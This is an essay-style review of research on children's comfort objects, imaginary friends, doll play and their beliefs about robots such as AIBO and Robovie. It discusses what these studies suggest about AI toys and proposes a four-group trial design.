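The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes how Bruce Hood of Bristol and Paul Bloom of Yale offered children an exact copy of a comfort object. They showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed able to copy anything. The machine was actually a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the replicas.

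In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Hood and Bloom showed children a machine that appeared to duplicate toys. A quarter of the children who had brought a toy they slept with refused to let the machine copy it, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Children who had brought a favourite toy that wasn't an attachment object were more willing to accept the copy.

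A child who refuses to use the machine may simply be wary of putting her toy in a strange box. Choosing the original afterwards is better evidence. The comparison with favourite toys also makes it unlikely that children just prefer whatever they already own. But a child might still suspect that the copy would smell wrong, or that adults who talk about perfect copies can't be trusted.

Hood and Bloom's second study avoids some of these problems. The object wasn't the child's own, so familiarity and smell can't explain the results. They put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of silver or that it had belonged to the Queen. Children who were told it was silver thought the copy was worth as much as the original, but those who were told it had belonged to the Queen valued the original more.

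For these children, an object's identity seems to depend partly on its history. A copy of the rabbit in the cot, with the same fur and missing eye, can't replace it because the copy wasn't there every night. Hood and Bloom compare this to adults' belief in "essences", invisible properties that make an original painting different from a perfect forgery. But a child could care about an object's history without believing that it contains anything invisible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

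Hood and Bloom's result goes further than Winnicott's claim about constancy. Washing a blanket changes its smell, but the children in their study resisted a copy even when they could perceive no difference from the original. Hood and Bloom didn't offer children a choice between an altered original and an unaltered copy, which would be closer to what happens when a company changes a toy's voice.

The University of Bristol also describes a child called Laurel, who lost a toy called Mouse in a park. Someone who had seen a photograph knitted a replacement. Laurel noticed the difference and was still delighted with the new mouse, but never became as attached to it as to the original.

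Unlike a silent toy, an AI toy has part of its history outside its body, in stored conversations that the maker can load into a new one. Children may find such a transfer odd. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom used a similar machine to "copy" a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. The children thought that more of the hamster's physical properties than of its memories had carried over to the duplicate. A replacement AI toy could have all of the old toy's memories and none of its stains. Nobody knows whether a child would accept it as the same friend, which matters when a maker repairs or replaces a broken toy.

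Gjersoe, Hall and Hood conclude in *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached* that children believe a toy has a mind only if they are attached to it.

### Barbies or a tablet for seven weeks

People claim that silent toys give children both comfort and practice at understanding minds. For a long time, the evidence for the second benefit was poor. Lillard, Lerner and colleagues (2012) reviewed research on pretend play and concluded that the evidence on social skills leaned against the idea that pretending is crucial. Pretending might be one of several routes to the same skills, or a by-product of something else that drives development.

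Correlations can't show cause, so researchers at Cardiff University recruited 81 children aged four to eight in South Wales for a randomised trial (Gerson, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *Doll play improves false belief reasoning*). Each child in the doll group chose three Barbie or Ken dolls to take home. Children in the tablet group took home a tablet with three open-ended games about building a city, styling characters' hair and cooking. The researchers asked parents to encourage play with the assigned toy at least three times a week and otherwise left families to do as they liked. Seventy-three children, 38 from the doll group and 35 from the tablet group, returned for a second visit after about seven weeks on average. According to the parents' diaries, children had played with the assigned toy for at least 230 minutes on average.

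The main measure was the sandbox task, a false-belief task, which tests whether a child can predict what someone will do on the basis of a mistaken belief. In the usual version a child is simply right or wrong, and most eight-year-olds are right. The sandbox task measures how wrong:

1. On a screen, one character buries an object in a sandbox and leaves.
2. A second character digs it up and buries it somewhere else.
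3. The child marks the place where the first character will look. The correct answer is the original spot.
4. The researchers measure the distance in pixels from the mark to that spot. The score is positive if the child's mark is shifted towards the new hiding place and negative if it is shifted the other way.

A child who marks a point 60 pixels towards the new hiding place scores 60, which suggests that her own knowledge of where the object is has biased her answer. At each visit, the children did two of these trials and two memory trials, which asked only where the object was at first. The memory trials help to distinguish a child who misjudges a belief from one who has forgotten the story.

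The doll group's false-belief scores improved more than the tablet group's (F(1,68) = 5.20, p = .026). The type of toy explained about 7% of the variation in improvement that age and sex didn't explain, a moderate effect. The groups didn't differ on the memory trials, and the difference in false-belief scores remained when the researchers adjusted for memory (p = .040).

This is real evidence that the dolls had an effect, but it rests on two false-belief trials per visit. The scoring adds some noise, because a child who errs by 60 pixels in one direction and then by 60 in the other averages zero, the same as a child who is right both times. The researchers tested the children only once after the play period, so the benefit may have faded by the following month. Almost all the children were white, and most had a parent with a degree.

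In the doll group, children who had more problems with other children, according to their parents, improved more (a correlation of .47). In the tablet group the correlation was −.25, which could easily be due to chance. Gerson and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and a correlation among 38 children would need to be confirmed in another trial before it could support recommending dolls for lonely children.

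### Why dolls might help

Gerson and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as speculative. The first is that dolls get children thinking about what characters think and feel. In four-minute laboratory play sessions, the researchers counted children's references to internal states, meaning thoughts, feelings, wishes and intentions. Before taking any toys home, children referred to the internal states of other people or characters about twice as often with dolls as with tablets, although the averages were low (1.09 against 0.53). At the second visit, this gap was larger in the doll group than in the tablet group. Children who had spent weeks with the dolls referred to others' internal states about as often when playing alone as with an experimenter, while the tablet group did so more with the experimenter.

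Earlier studies at Cardiff University suggest the same. The university's *Doll play activates brain regions associated with empathy and social skills* reports that a brain region involved in thinking about other people was active when children played with dolls by themselves. Gerson and colleagues report that it was more active than when the children played alone with tablets. The university's *Doll play prompts children to talk about others' thoughts and emotions* links activity in that region to internal-state language.

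The second explanation is that the dolls may have helped by leading children to talk more with other people. Parents reported that children were more likely to play with a sibling, parent or friend when they had dolls and more likely to play alone when they had a tablet. A related Cardiff study found that children with more autistic traits tried to start a conversation with an adult in the room when researchers asked them to play alone with dolls.

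The trial doesn't show which explanation is right. Improvement didn't correlate with how much children played or whom they played with, and nobody recorded what they said at home. The answer matters for AI toys. If dolls help because the child invents their lines, a talking doll might remove much of the benefit. If dolls help by attracting siblings, a talking doll might attract them too, or it might make them unnecessary.

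It is also possible that the tablets held children back. Gerson and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because children in the tablet group still talked about others' minds when they played with a partner, but comparison with a group that received no toy would have been more convincing. *The effects of fantastical pretend-play on the development of executive functions* describes a five-week trial that included such a comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 110 children aged three to five to fantastical pretend play, non-imaginative play or their normal routine. Only the pretend-play group improved in executive functions, the skills children use to control their attention and behaviour. The trial did not test false-belief reasoning, but its result makes it more plausible that pretending itself can help.

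### Mattel's part in the research

Mattel has a financial interest in the results. Mattel's *The Benefits of Doll Play According to Neuroscience* states that Barbie commissioned the 2020 brain study, which collected full data from 33 of 42 children. Cardiff University's *Doll play allows children to develop and practice social skills* (2023) describes a study of 57 children as part of a "long-term study commissioned by Mattel". The trial collected data from August 2022 to August 2023 under the same lead researcher, so Mattel probably funded it too. Cardiff University's press release about the trial, *Playing with dolls improves understanding of others* (2026), mentions Barbie dolls but not Mattel.

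Random assignment makes it hard for a sponsor to bias the comparison between the two groups. The choice of tablets as the comparison is a more reasonable worry, because it suits a doll company. No group received a teddy bear or a box of toy animals, which might have worked just as well for less money. The claims became narrower before publication. The preprint, *Doll Play Improves Social Processing*, said that dolls improved "theory of mind", while the published title refers only to false-belief reasoning, which the sandbox task measures.

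### The missing trial

The Cardiff trial did not include a talking doll. In *People, Robots, and Dolls*, Garmon, Sweezy and Severson (2026) looked at how children's theory of mind relates to the mental states they attribute to a human, a robot or a doll. Their study concerns children's beliefs, so a trial would be needed to find out how weeks of play with each one change a child.

A useful trial would give every child with a new doll the same physical toy and vary only its speech:

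| Group | What the doll does | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Silent doll | Nothing | Repeats the Cardiff doll condition |
| Echo doll | Repeats, in its own voice, lines the child gives it | Adds a voice but leaves the child as author |
| AI doll | Composes its own replies with a language model | Adds a second author |
| No new toy | The family carries on as usual | Shows whether any of the dolls help |

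The experiment includes an echo doll because the AI doll both speaks and generates its own words, while the silent doll does neither. If children with the echo doll did as well as those with the silent doll, but children with the AI doll did worse, the likely cause would be that they no longer decided what the doll said. If children with the AI doll did best, the doll might be acting more like a playmate.

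The trial would have to be much larger than Cardiff's. If the true effect were as large as the one Gerson and colleagues found, comparing two groups would require about 50 children in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But the difference between two dolls is probably smaller than the difference between a doll and a tablet. If it were half as large, each group would need about 200 children, or about 800 across four groups.

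The study should use several measures of theory of mind, including the sandbox task. Testers who don't know which doll a child had should give these tests and repeat them six months later. Short home recordings, made with the family's consent and in the same way for every group, would show how often children talk about others' minds and who else joins in. At the end, the researchers could also repeat Passman and Weisberg's playroom test with the children who had become attached to their doll. Of those with an AI doll, half would have it switched on during the test and the rest would have it switched off.

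The researchers would also need to stop the manufacturer from updating the AI doll's language model or persona during the trial. Otherwise, children who started in March and June might get different versions of the doll. Even without updates, the doll's replies would vary from child to child, so the researchers would have to keep transcripts to know what treatment each child had received.

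## Studies of children who have imaginary friends

Studies of imaginary companions compare children who already have one with children who don't, because researchers can't give a child an invisible friend the way the Cardiff team gave children dolls. Any other difference between the two groups could therefore explain the result.

Most researchers use some version of an interview from Marjorie Taylor's laboratory at the University of Oregon. The interviewer explains that some friends are real, like the children who live on the same street, while others are make-believe, and asks whether the child has a pretend friend. A child who says yes then answers questions about the friend's name, age and appearance, what the child likes and dislikes about it, and where it sleeps. A parent answers separately, and the researchers ask further questions if the two accounts disagree. This helps to exclude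 friends that a child makes up on the spot and real children whom the interviewer has mistaken for imaginary ones. Adults can also mistake an imaginary friend for a real child. Science Friday's *The Truth About Imaginary Friends* reports that Taylor assumed her three-year-old daughter's friend Michael Rose was a boy from daycare until her daughter mentioned that he had a barn full of giraffes.

Parents and children often disagree about whether the child has an imaginary friend. *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics* (Davis, Meins and Fernyhough, 2014) counted 68 five-year-olds as having one, but only 34 of the mothers confirmed it. The researchers accepted the others because the children described their friends convincingly, often adding that the friend was a secret. In *Theory of Mind and Children's Engagement in Fantasy Worlds* (Dore and Lillard, 2015), parents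 confirmed only 4 of the 28 companions that children of about four reported, and the researchers concluded that many of the children hadn't understood the question. Such mistakes put some children in the wrong group, which can hide a real difference between children who have imaginary friends and those who don't.

### A phone call to an invisible friend

In a 1993 study, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 12 four-year-olds with imaginary companions and 15 without. They then gave each child a toy phone and asked those with imaginary companions to invite the companion to the laboratory. The other children had to phone a real friend and pretend that the friend had come.

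The children with imaginary companions readily pretended to phone their friend and have the friend visit. One friend needed eight minutes to travel across town. Another brought an imaginary father, who took the only spare chair while the friend sat on the child's lap. Many of the other children, who phoned a real friend, said that nobody had picked up or that the friend was too busy, and two refused to pretend at all. To check whether a real friend is harder to imagine in an empty chair, the researchers asked five more children with companions to phone a real friend. They scored 14 out of 15 for involvement in the pretence, about the same as children phoning an imaginary friend, while children without companions averaged 11. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the difference lay in the children rather than in the kind of friend they phoned.

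The researchers saw most of the children again, on average seven to nine months later. Ten of the 12 children who now made up the companion group acted out stories with blocks and small figures, compared with 4 of 13 in the other group, who mostly built towers and knocked them down. The companion group was also more likely to mime brushing their teeth with an imaginary toothbrush, which is more mature than using a finger as the brush. That difference was significant only on a one-sided test.

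The children who pretended more were about as good as the other group at telling fantasy from reality. Both groups had to say, for example, which of two boys could eat his cookie, the one who had a real cookie or the one who was pretending to have one.

The companions had lasted about as well as the real friendships. Seven of the 12 children still played with the same companion, and 9 of the 14 in the other group still played with the same real friend. Descriptions of both had changed to a similar degree. The children reported new hair colours for some imaginary friends and some real ones. One boy said that his friend Tompy had been "defective" and had died.

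### Talking about minds and passing tests about them

The best-known evidence linking imaginary companions to a better theory of mind comes from Taylor and Stephanie Carlson's study of 152 three- and four-year-olds, *The Relation between Individual Differences in Fantasy and Theory of Mind* (1997). They interviewed the children about their fantasy lives and gave them a set of theory-of-mind tasks a week later. Among the four-year-olds, those with richer fantasy lives did better, and differences in verbal intelligence didn't explain the result. But the measure of fantasy also included impersonation, in which a child pretends to be a character instead of befriending one. *Imaginary Companions and Impersonated Characters* (Carlson and Taylor, 2005) found that girls were more likely to create companions and boys more likely to act out their characters, so a study that counted only companions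 would miss much of boys' pretend play.

*The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* reports that theory of mind at age four predicted how well these children understood emotions at the school-age follow-up. Children who did not impersonate characters scored lower on emotion understanding, but there were very few of them. The University of Washington reports that 95% of the school-age group did impersonate. Dore and Lillard summarize the follow-up as finding that impersonation was associated with social understanding but a broader measure of fantasy was not. The follow-up is therefore weaker evidence for a link between social understanding and imaginary friends in particular than it may appear.

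Davis, Meins and Fernyhough tested 159 five-year-olds and found no link between having an imaginary companion and understanding other people's minds. They used six standard tasks, most of them about beliefs, such as predicting what someone will think is in a box with unexpected contents. Children with companions passed an average of 4.2 tasks and the others passed 4.0. This difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for verbal ability, family background and sex. A sample this size could have missed a difference of less than about half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 of a task, so a modest advantage remains possible.

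The same children did differ in how they talked about people. When the researchers asked each child to describe a real best friend, 30% of the descriptions from children with imaginary companions were about what the friend wanted, felt or thought, compared with 13% from the other children. Descriptions such as "She rides a bicycle" didn't count. Children who described their friends' minds were no better at the theory-of-mind tasks. The researchers take this as a gap between competence and performance. Most five-year-olds can work out what someone believes if an experimenter asks them to, but they vary in how often they think about it unprompted.

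This could partly reconcile the two studies. Davis and colleagues also point out that two of the three kinds of task in the 1997 study tested whether children understood different perspectives, for example that a sponge can look like a rock, rather than beliefs. An imaginary friend may give a child practice in noticing other points of view without teaching the child anything new about false beliefs.

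Studies of communication fit this explanation. In an experiment by Roby and Kidd, which Davis and colleagues describe, a child had to help an experimenter behind a barrier choose one of four pictures. The pictures might all show the same clown, with a red or green collar and a top hat or a bobble hat. Children with imaginary companions were better at naming only the detail that identified the right picture. When they listened to a description instead, they did no better than other children. Trionfi and Reese found that children with imaginary companions told richer stories, both from fiction and from their own lives, although their vocabulary and grammar were no more advanced.

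Having an invisible friend may get a child used to explaining things that her listener doesn't know. Nobody else can see the friend, so a child who doesn't want her father to sit on it has to tell him where it is.

Davis, Meins and Fernyhough also studied private speech, the talking to oneself that Vygotsky regarded as a stage on the way to silent thought. In *Individual differences in children's private speech* (2013), they observed 148 five-year-olds during free play. Children with imaginary companions talked to themselves more, and in particular did more of the muttering and whispering that comes shortly before speech goes silent. Again, the content of their speech was much the same as that of the other children.

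### Equals and dependants

Tracy Gleason of Wellesley College has studied children's relationships with imaginary friends. As described earlier, children tend to treat invisible friends as equals and to look after personified toys. Gleason and Hohmann found that children reported much the same interactions with an imaginary companion as with a real friend who liked them back. They were more willing to play or share a secret with the companion than with a child who didn't return their friendship.

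Gleason also found that children with invisible friends knew more about other people's social relationships than children with personified toys or no companion, according to *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status*. This would make sense if dealing with an equal takes more negotiation than looking after a toy. But Davis, Meins and Fernyhough compared children with the two kinds of companion on everything they measured and found no differences.

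Looking after someone can itself help a child. In *Playing Those Mind Games, Forever*, Tucker describes a three-year-old girl who was terrified of ghosts until someone gave her a small box said to contain a baby ghost that needed care. She carried it around for over a week, then lost interest, and the fear didn't return. This is only one anecdote, but a box that talked and offered to teach her things would probably have been harder to look after.

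### Autistic children, only children and teenagers at risk

Psychologists long assumed that autistic children would rarely invent companions, because clinicians diagnose autism partly by difficulty with imaginative play. In *Imaginary Companions in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Davis, Simon and colleagues (2018) asked the parents of 111 autistic children and 104 typically developing children about imaginary companions. Sixteen per cent of the autistic children had one, compared with 45% of the others. The autistic children's companions were more often toys and appeared at a later age, but parents described similar uses in both groups, mainly company and comfort.

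*Autistic children who create imaginary companions* (Davis, Slater and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of 124 parents of autistic children, found that 49% of the children had imaginary companions. These children were older, between 5 and 12, so they had had more time to invent one. Parents gave children with companions higher ratings for theory of mind (66 versus 56 on a scale from 21 to 84) and for social skills. These children didn't have more close friends than the others, but they were keener to make some.

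These differences are large, but there are two reasons for caution. For each child, the same parent reported both the companion and the skills, and a parent who pays close attention to a child's inner life may notice more of both. The researchers also adjusted for the children's ability to communicate, but the statistics they report imply that these adjusted comparisons included fewer than 40 of the 124 children.

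*The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children* uses interviews to describe how the companions eased loneliness, joined in games and conversation, helped the children manage their feelings and gave guidance about good and bad behaviour. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether only children use such friends differently from children with siblings. Loneliness is probably not the usual reason for having one. Taylor and Mottweiler report that children with companions tend to be less shy than others, and Davis and colleagues cite several studies against the idea that the companions make up for a lack of real friends.

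One study offers some evidence against treating an imaginary friend at age 12 as a warning sign, though parents may worry more about one at that age than at four. Taylor, Annmarie Hulette and Tom Dishion followed a different group of 152 children in Portland, Oregon, all at high risk of later problems, from age 12 to 18. Tucker reports that 13 had a companion at 12. The researchers counted an outcome as healthy if the young person had finished high school, stayed out of trouble with the police, wasn't using illegal drugs and had no psychiatric diagnosis. On average, those with companions did better than those without. Thirteen is too few to show that the companions protected them, since different outcomes for a few of them would change the result.

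### Which comes first

If children with imaginary friends do think more about other minds, the friends may have given them practice, as Paul Harris's simulation account implies. Alternatively, children who already find minds interesting may be the ones who invent friends.

Davis, Meins and Fernyhough lean towards the explanation that imaginary companions give children practice in thinking about minds. The companions confirmed by mothers had existed for 25 months on average, while the children had just started school and may not have known their best friends for long, so the companions probably came before the friendships. But this doesn't settle the matter, because a child's interest in minds could have come before both.

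Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues tested whether babies' ability to anticipate a reach is related to having imaginary companions later. They showed 19 Japanese infants, aged 4 to 10 months, videos of a hand or a mechanical claw reaching for one of two toys. An eye tracker recorded whether the baby looked at the target toy before the hand or claw reached it, which would suggest that the baby understood the goal. When the children turned four, their parents filled in a questionnaire about imaginary companions. Babies who had anticipated the claw better were more likely to have companions, or to have both kinds (invisible friends and personified objects). How well they had anticipated the human hand was unrelated to having companions. The researchers think that seeing goals in a machine may be an early form of seeing a personality in a toy.

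The study is clever but has very little data, and only four of the 19 children had no companion. On average, the babies looked at the claw's target after the claw had reached it, so doing "better" often meant looking there with less delay. The estimated effect was 0.57 on a standardised scale, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.89, so the tendency could be anywhere from slight to very strong.

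Angeline Lillard and Robert Kavanaugh found that having an imaginary companion at three predicted better later performance on false-belief tasks, which test theory of mind. Lillard has also argued, with other colleagues, that theory of mind may come first, because it makes social pretend play possible. Moriguchi and colleagues conclude that the influence probably runs in both directions.

Dore and Lillard tested 57 children twice, seven months apart, to see which improved most in theory of mind. Three measures of interest in fantasy, including a liking for fantasy books and games, predicted improvement, but parents' reports of imaginary companions did not. I would not treat this as strong evidence for or against a link between imaginary companions and theory of mind.

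All three results were only just significant. The researchers measured interest in fantasy at the second visit, assuming it had hardly changed since the first. One measure was belief in Santa Claus, the Easter Bunny and the Tooth Fairy, which isn't really pretending, because the child thinks they exist.

Parents could influence both whether children have imaginary companions and how well they understand other minds. Moriguchi and colleagues cite a study in which parents who talked more to their babies about thoughts and feelings were more likely to have children with companions a few years later, and Dore and Lillard cite several studies that link such talk by mothers to children's theory of mind. The Cardiff doll trial avoids this problem through random assignment, and its result makes the practice account more believable. But the trial tested seven weeks of play with a Barbie, which is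 different from having an invisible friend for two years.

### Friends who won't do as they are told

Taylor and Alison Shawber-Sachet were surprised by how many imaginary friends were disagreeable, according to Tucker. Children told them "She's mean", "She won't go away" and "She keeps bossing me around". Others complained of friends who talked too loudly or wouldn't share. One four-year-old girl described her friend Elfi Welfi, a tie-dyed vet the height of a little finger, as "kind of like a terrorist". The University of Oregon lists a 2007 chapter by Taylor, Carlson and Shawber on autonomy and control in children's play with their imaginary companions.

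Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi (2003), in *The Illusion of Independent Agency*, describe a man who had two invisible friends, Hood and Bing, between the ages of three and five. Hood was an ordinary playmate, while Bing was cleverer and funnier than Hood or the boy and was often too busy to come. Many of the man's memories were of talking to Hood about Bing, wondering what Bing was doing that day and wishing he would turn up.

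Such complaints are common but far from universal. In the 2018 comparison by Davis and colleagues, parents of 8 out of 18 typically developing children said the child disliked something about the companion, while none of the 18 parents of autistic children said so. Some children seem to enjoy having a friend they control completely.

Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi think practice may explain the disobedience. After enough practice, a driver changes gear without noticing. Similarly, a child who has imagined Bing every day for a year may no longer notice herself deciding what he says, so the words seem to come from him. The researchers call this the illusion of independent agency.

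They tested the idea on adults, who can describe their experiences better than four-year-olds can. Of 50 fiction writers, 92% reported at least some experience of characters who seemed to act for themselves. Published writers reported more of it than the others did, and in more detail. The children's author Enid Blyton wrote of a character's joke, "I couldn't have thought of that myself in a hundred years!" The pattern fits the practice explanation, although published writers may also have learned that this is how novelists talk about their work. The explanation also seems to predict that children's companions become more unruly the longer they last, but nobody has shown this.

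Carlson suggests that children can use imaginary friends to rehearse conflict safely, so a disobedient friend might be good for a child. *The bully in my mind* tested a version of this idea with 107 children aged three to eight, on the hypothesis that even a bad relationship with a companion would help because the child still has to take another point of view. Instead, children with negative relationships had lower social competence than children with positive ones, whether the friend was real or imaginary. Quarrelling with an imaginary friend may do harm, or children who get on badly with other children may invent friends who behave like them. Neither explanation gives toy companies a reason to make a bossy toy.

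### Whether the child knows

A girl who says her imaginary friend won't leave her alone may seem to believe the friend is real. Some families go out of their way to accommodate these friends. Taylor and colleagues heard from one family that waited for large tables at restaurants so the companions could sit down, and from another whose child wanted the television left on when everyone went out, in case the friend got bored.

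Most children appear to know that their imaginary friends are pretend. Taylor and Mottweiler reviewed interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends. One child seemed to think her friend was real, two were a little unclear, and the other 83 showed no sign of confusion. In about 40% of the laboratory's interviews, children said without prompting that the friend was pretend. When the interviewer asked a five-year-old boy how he had met his friend, he replied, "I just made him up in my head." A four-year-old girl said, "Her is a fake animal."

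Asking children directly works less well. In the 1993 study, the experimenter asked the children whether they could see and touch the friend in the chair, and whether she could too. Many said yes to both. But so did children without companions who had needed a lot of coaxing to pretend that a real friend was there, and they obviously knew the chair was empty. So a "yes" meant the child was still playing. Four of the 12 children with companions said yes to at least one of these questions and also pointed out that it was all pretend.

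The figure of 83 out of 86 may be somewhat too high. The interviewer starts by describing pretend friends as make-believe, which tells the child what to call hers. The interview could also miss a child who truly believes her friend is real, because she might answer that she has no pretend friends. Bla-Bla's inventor, who at first denied having a pretend friend, may have been such a child or just misunderstood the question. The children's unprompted remarks are better evidence.

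When a child reports hearing someone who isn't there, a doctor has to judge whether it is an imaginary companion or a hallucination. *From Phenomenology to Neurophysiological Understanding of Hallucinations in Children and Adolescents* says that, unlike with hallucinations, children can usually summon companions at will and enjoy their company. But a child may neither control nor enjoy a disobedient companion, so a friend who won't go away isn't by itself a symptom. A doctor can probably learn more from whether the child knows the friend is pretend.

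### Surprise with only one author

An imaginary friend does not always do what the child wants. Bing, by the child's own account, refused to come. An AI toy is available whenever someone has charged it, and its maker has probably programmed it to be cheerful, so it might do what the child wants more reliably than Bing did.

The source of the refusal differs. When Bing was too busy to play, the boy had come up with the reason himself from what he knew about older and more impressive boys, though he may not have felt that he was doing it. Bing couldn't use a word the boy had never heard, or want something the boy couldn't imagine wanting. An AI toy can easily use words a child has never heard, and its persona may include aims that come from the company, such as keeping the conversation going.

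Even a disobedient invisible friend gives a child the practice that Harris describes, whether or not she notices. With an AI toy, she interprets replies instead and has less to explain, because everyone else in the room can hear the toy.

Researchers who want to compare imaginary friends with AI toys can't rely on asking children who is in charge. A child might truthfully say that her invisible friend never listens and her AI toy always does. Taylor's other questions would be more useful, such as how the child met the friend and where it is when it isn't with her. A child who answers "I made it up" would be right about an imaginary friend such as a house ghost, but mostly wrong about an AI toy.

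Children who know their imaginary friends are pretend may still be fooled by a talking toy. In the 1993 study, parents said that 26 of the 27 children firmly believed in Santa Claus. These four-year-olds could tell a pretend cookie from a real one, but adults had told them Santa was real, and the presents seemed to confirm it. An AI toy also comes from adults, and it answers when the child speaks to it.

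## Experiments with robots and chatbots that answer

Since the early 2000s, researchers have brought machines that respond to children into the laboratory and asked children what the machines are. They have mostly used robots that followed a script or that a hidden adult controlled. In most of these experiments, researchers study what children believe about the machine. In a few, they change what children hear about it, or how it talks, and measure whether children trust it less or feel less close to it.

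### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

*Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, by Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, compared Sony's robot dog AIBO with a stuffed dog of about the same size. Eighty children, from nearly three to just over six years old, played with each dog while a researcher asked them about it. Some were asked whether the dog would eat a biscuit or could feel happy, and others whether it could be their friend and whether it was OK to hit it. The question about hitting concerns moral standing, meaning whether it matters for the dog's own sake how people treat it. The researchers also filmed the children and counted their actions.

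| | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Answers treating it as alive | 25% | 20% |
| Answers giving it mental states | 66% | 64% |
| Answers treating it as a possible friend | 76% | 82% |
| Answers giving it moral standing | 63% | 67% |
| Times children startled or were wary of it | 143 | 1 |
| Times children expected it to respond | 683 | 180 |
| Times children handled it roughly | 39 | 184 |
| Times children moved it or made sounds for it | 20 | 207 |

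The children gave almost the same answers about the two dogs but behaved differently towards them. One child put a ball in front of AIBO and told it to kick. Another threw a toy for the stuffed dog, said "Go get it!" and then hopped the dog over to fetch it.

The last row of the table comes fairly close to testing Turkle's claim that children project less onto toys that do something. Children animated the stuffed dog ten times as often as AIBO, even though AIBO couldn't talk. This isn't surprising, since AIBO moves by itself, but it does show that a responsive toy does some of what a child would otherwise do for it.

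The difference in rough handling is harder to interpret. AIBO had a hard body, cost about $1,500 and might move when a child touched it, so concern for its feelings is only one possible reason for not throwing it.

The similar answers may also hide a difference between pretending and believing, because a child doing either would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. A child who says that a stuffed dog feels happy may be pretending, while a child who says the same of AIBO may believe it.

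### A dog on a screen

Naomi Aguiar and Marjorie Taylor tried to get around this problem by asking children to guess what another child meant. Aguiar (2016) reports two such studies in *The Biological, Psychological, and Social Properties Children and Adults Attribute to Virtual Agents*. Children played with a stuffed pug and a virtual pug in Nintendogs, a handheld console game in which the player feeds and brushes a puppy. They then watched a video of a child who owned the same two dogs and made remarks such as "I love him", and guessed which dog each remark was about.

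In the first study, 16 children aged four to six could say that a remark was about the stuffed dog, the virtual dog or possibly either, and they often chose "either". Aguiar and Taylor removed that option for the second study, which had 33 children aged five and six. Most of these children thought the child in the video was talking about the stuffed dog when the remark was about feeling safe in a hug (27 of 33), being protected (25), love (24) or company when lonely (23). Most chose the virtual dog for remarks about being entertained (24) or a dog that always wanted to play (26). Twenty-five of the 33 wanted to play with the virtual dog themselves.

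The children split almost evenly over which dog was "a really good friend", and showed no clear preference on several remarks about the dog having a mind of its own, such as being able to surprise its owner, even though the virtual pug moved almost constantly and the stuffed one never did. This fits the finding that imaginary companions can seem disobedient, since a child can imagine that a toy might act even if it never does.

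Aguiar and Taylor tested 25 remarks and found a clear preference on nine, where chance alone would probably produce only one or two. But some of the pattern arises because children can't cuddle a pug on a screen. In a later study, 30 children aged five to eight also preferred a doll to a virtual child for love, companionship and sharing private things. An AI toy has the soft body of the stuffed dog and some of the entertainment value of the game, so we can't tell from either result how children would think of one.

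### A robot in the closet

Children may say it is wrong to hit a robot without thinking the robot would mind. Gail Melson and colleagues gave 72 children aged 7 to 15 time with AIBO and with a live Australian Shepherd, according to the British Psychological Society. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports that 76% of these children granted AIBO moral standing and 86% granted it to the live dog. But two of the five moral questions were whether it would be OK to destroy AIBO or throw it in the garbage, and a child might object to doing that to any expensive computer.

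Kahn and colleagues staged a scene in which an adult treated a robot badly and the robot objected. Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie shook hands with them, told them about coral, complimented their shoes, which it wrongly called orange, and asked for a hug, which 94% gave. Then a second experimenter interrupted a guessing game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie replied that this wasn't fair because it hadn't finished its turn. When the experimenter said Robovie was just a robot, it said that this hurt its feelings, and on the way into the closet it said it was scared.

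A researcher then interviewed each child for 50 minutes. The table shows what percentage of each age group agreed with some of the main statements.

| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 |
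| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 |

Overall, 54% of the children objected to putting Robovie in the closet, while 98% would have objected to putting a person there and none objected to a broom. The researchers also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning, which required a child to say that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or harm. Thirty-one per cent of the children passed when asked about Robovie, and 74% when asked about a person.

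One weakness is that every child heard Robovie say that it had feelings shortly before a researcher asked whether it did. Without a group in which Robovie went into the closet quietly, we can't tell how much the robot's words influenced the answers. If the influence was large, the result is less informative about children's beliefs in general, but more worrying for a parent whose child owns a toy that complains about being put away.

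The age difference is easier to trust, because all three groups saw the same scene. Fifteen-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children, though most still thought Robovie could be a friend. The study included no adults, so it can't show whether scepticism keeps growing after fifteen. It also included no children under nine, which leaves out preschoolers, the children most likely to own a talking bear.

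Robovie couldn't hold this conversation on its own, so a hidden operator controlled it, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". At the end of the interview, the researcher mentioned another child who thought someone at a nearby computer was controlling the robot. Eighty-one per cent of the children said the other child was wrong. They thought the robot's words were its own, when in fact they came from adults. The 15-year-olds were no better at detecting this than the 9-year-olds.

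### Neither alive nor not alive

When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% wouldn't choose. One of them said, "he's half living, half not."

In the AIBO study, Kahn and colleagues had already suggested that machines like these might belong to a new category. Children may see a responsive robot as a distinct kind of thing that resembles an animal in some ways and a machine in others. If so, asking whether it is alive is a bad question, like asking whether an orange object is red or yellow when orange is a separate colour related to both.

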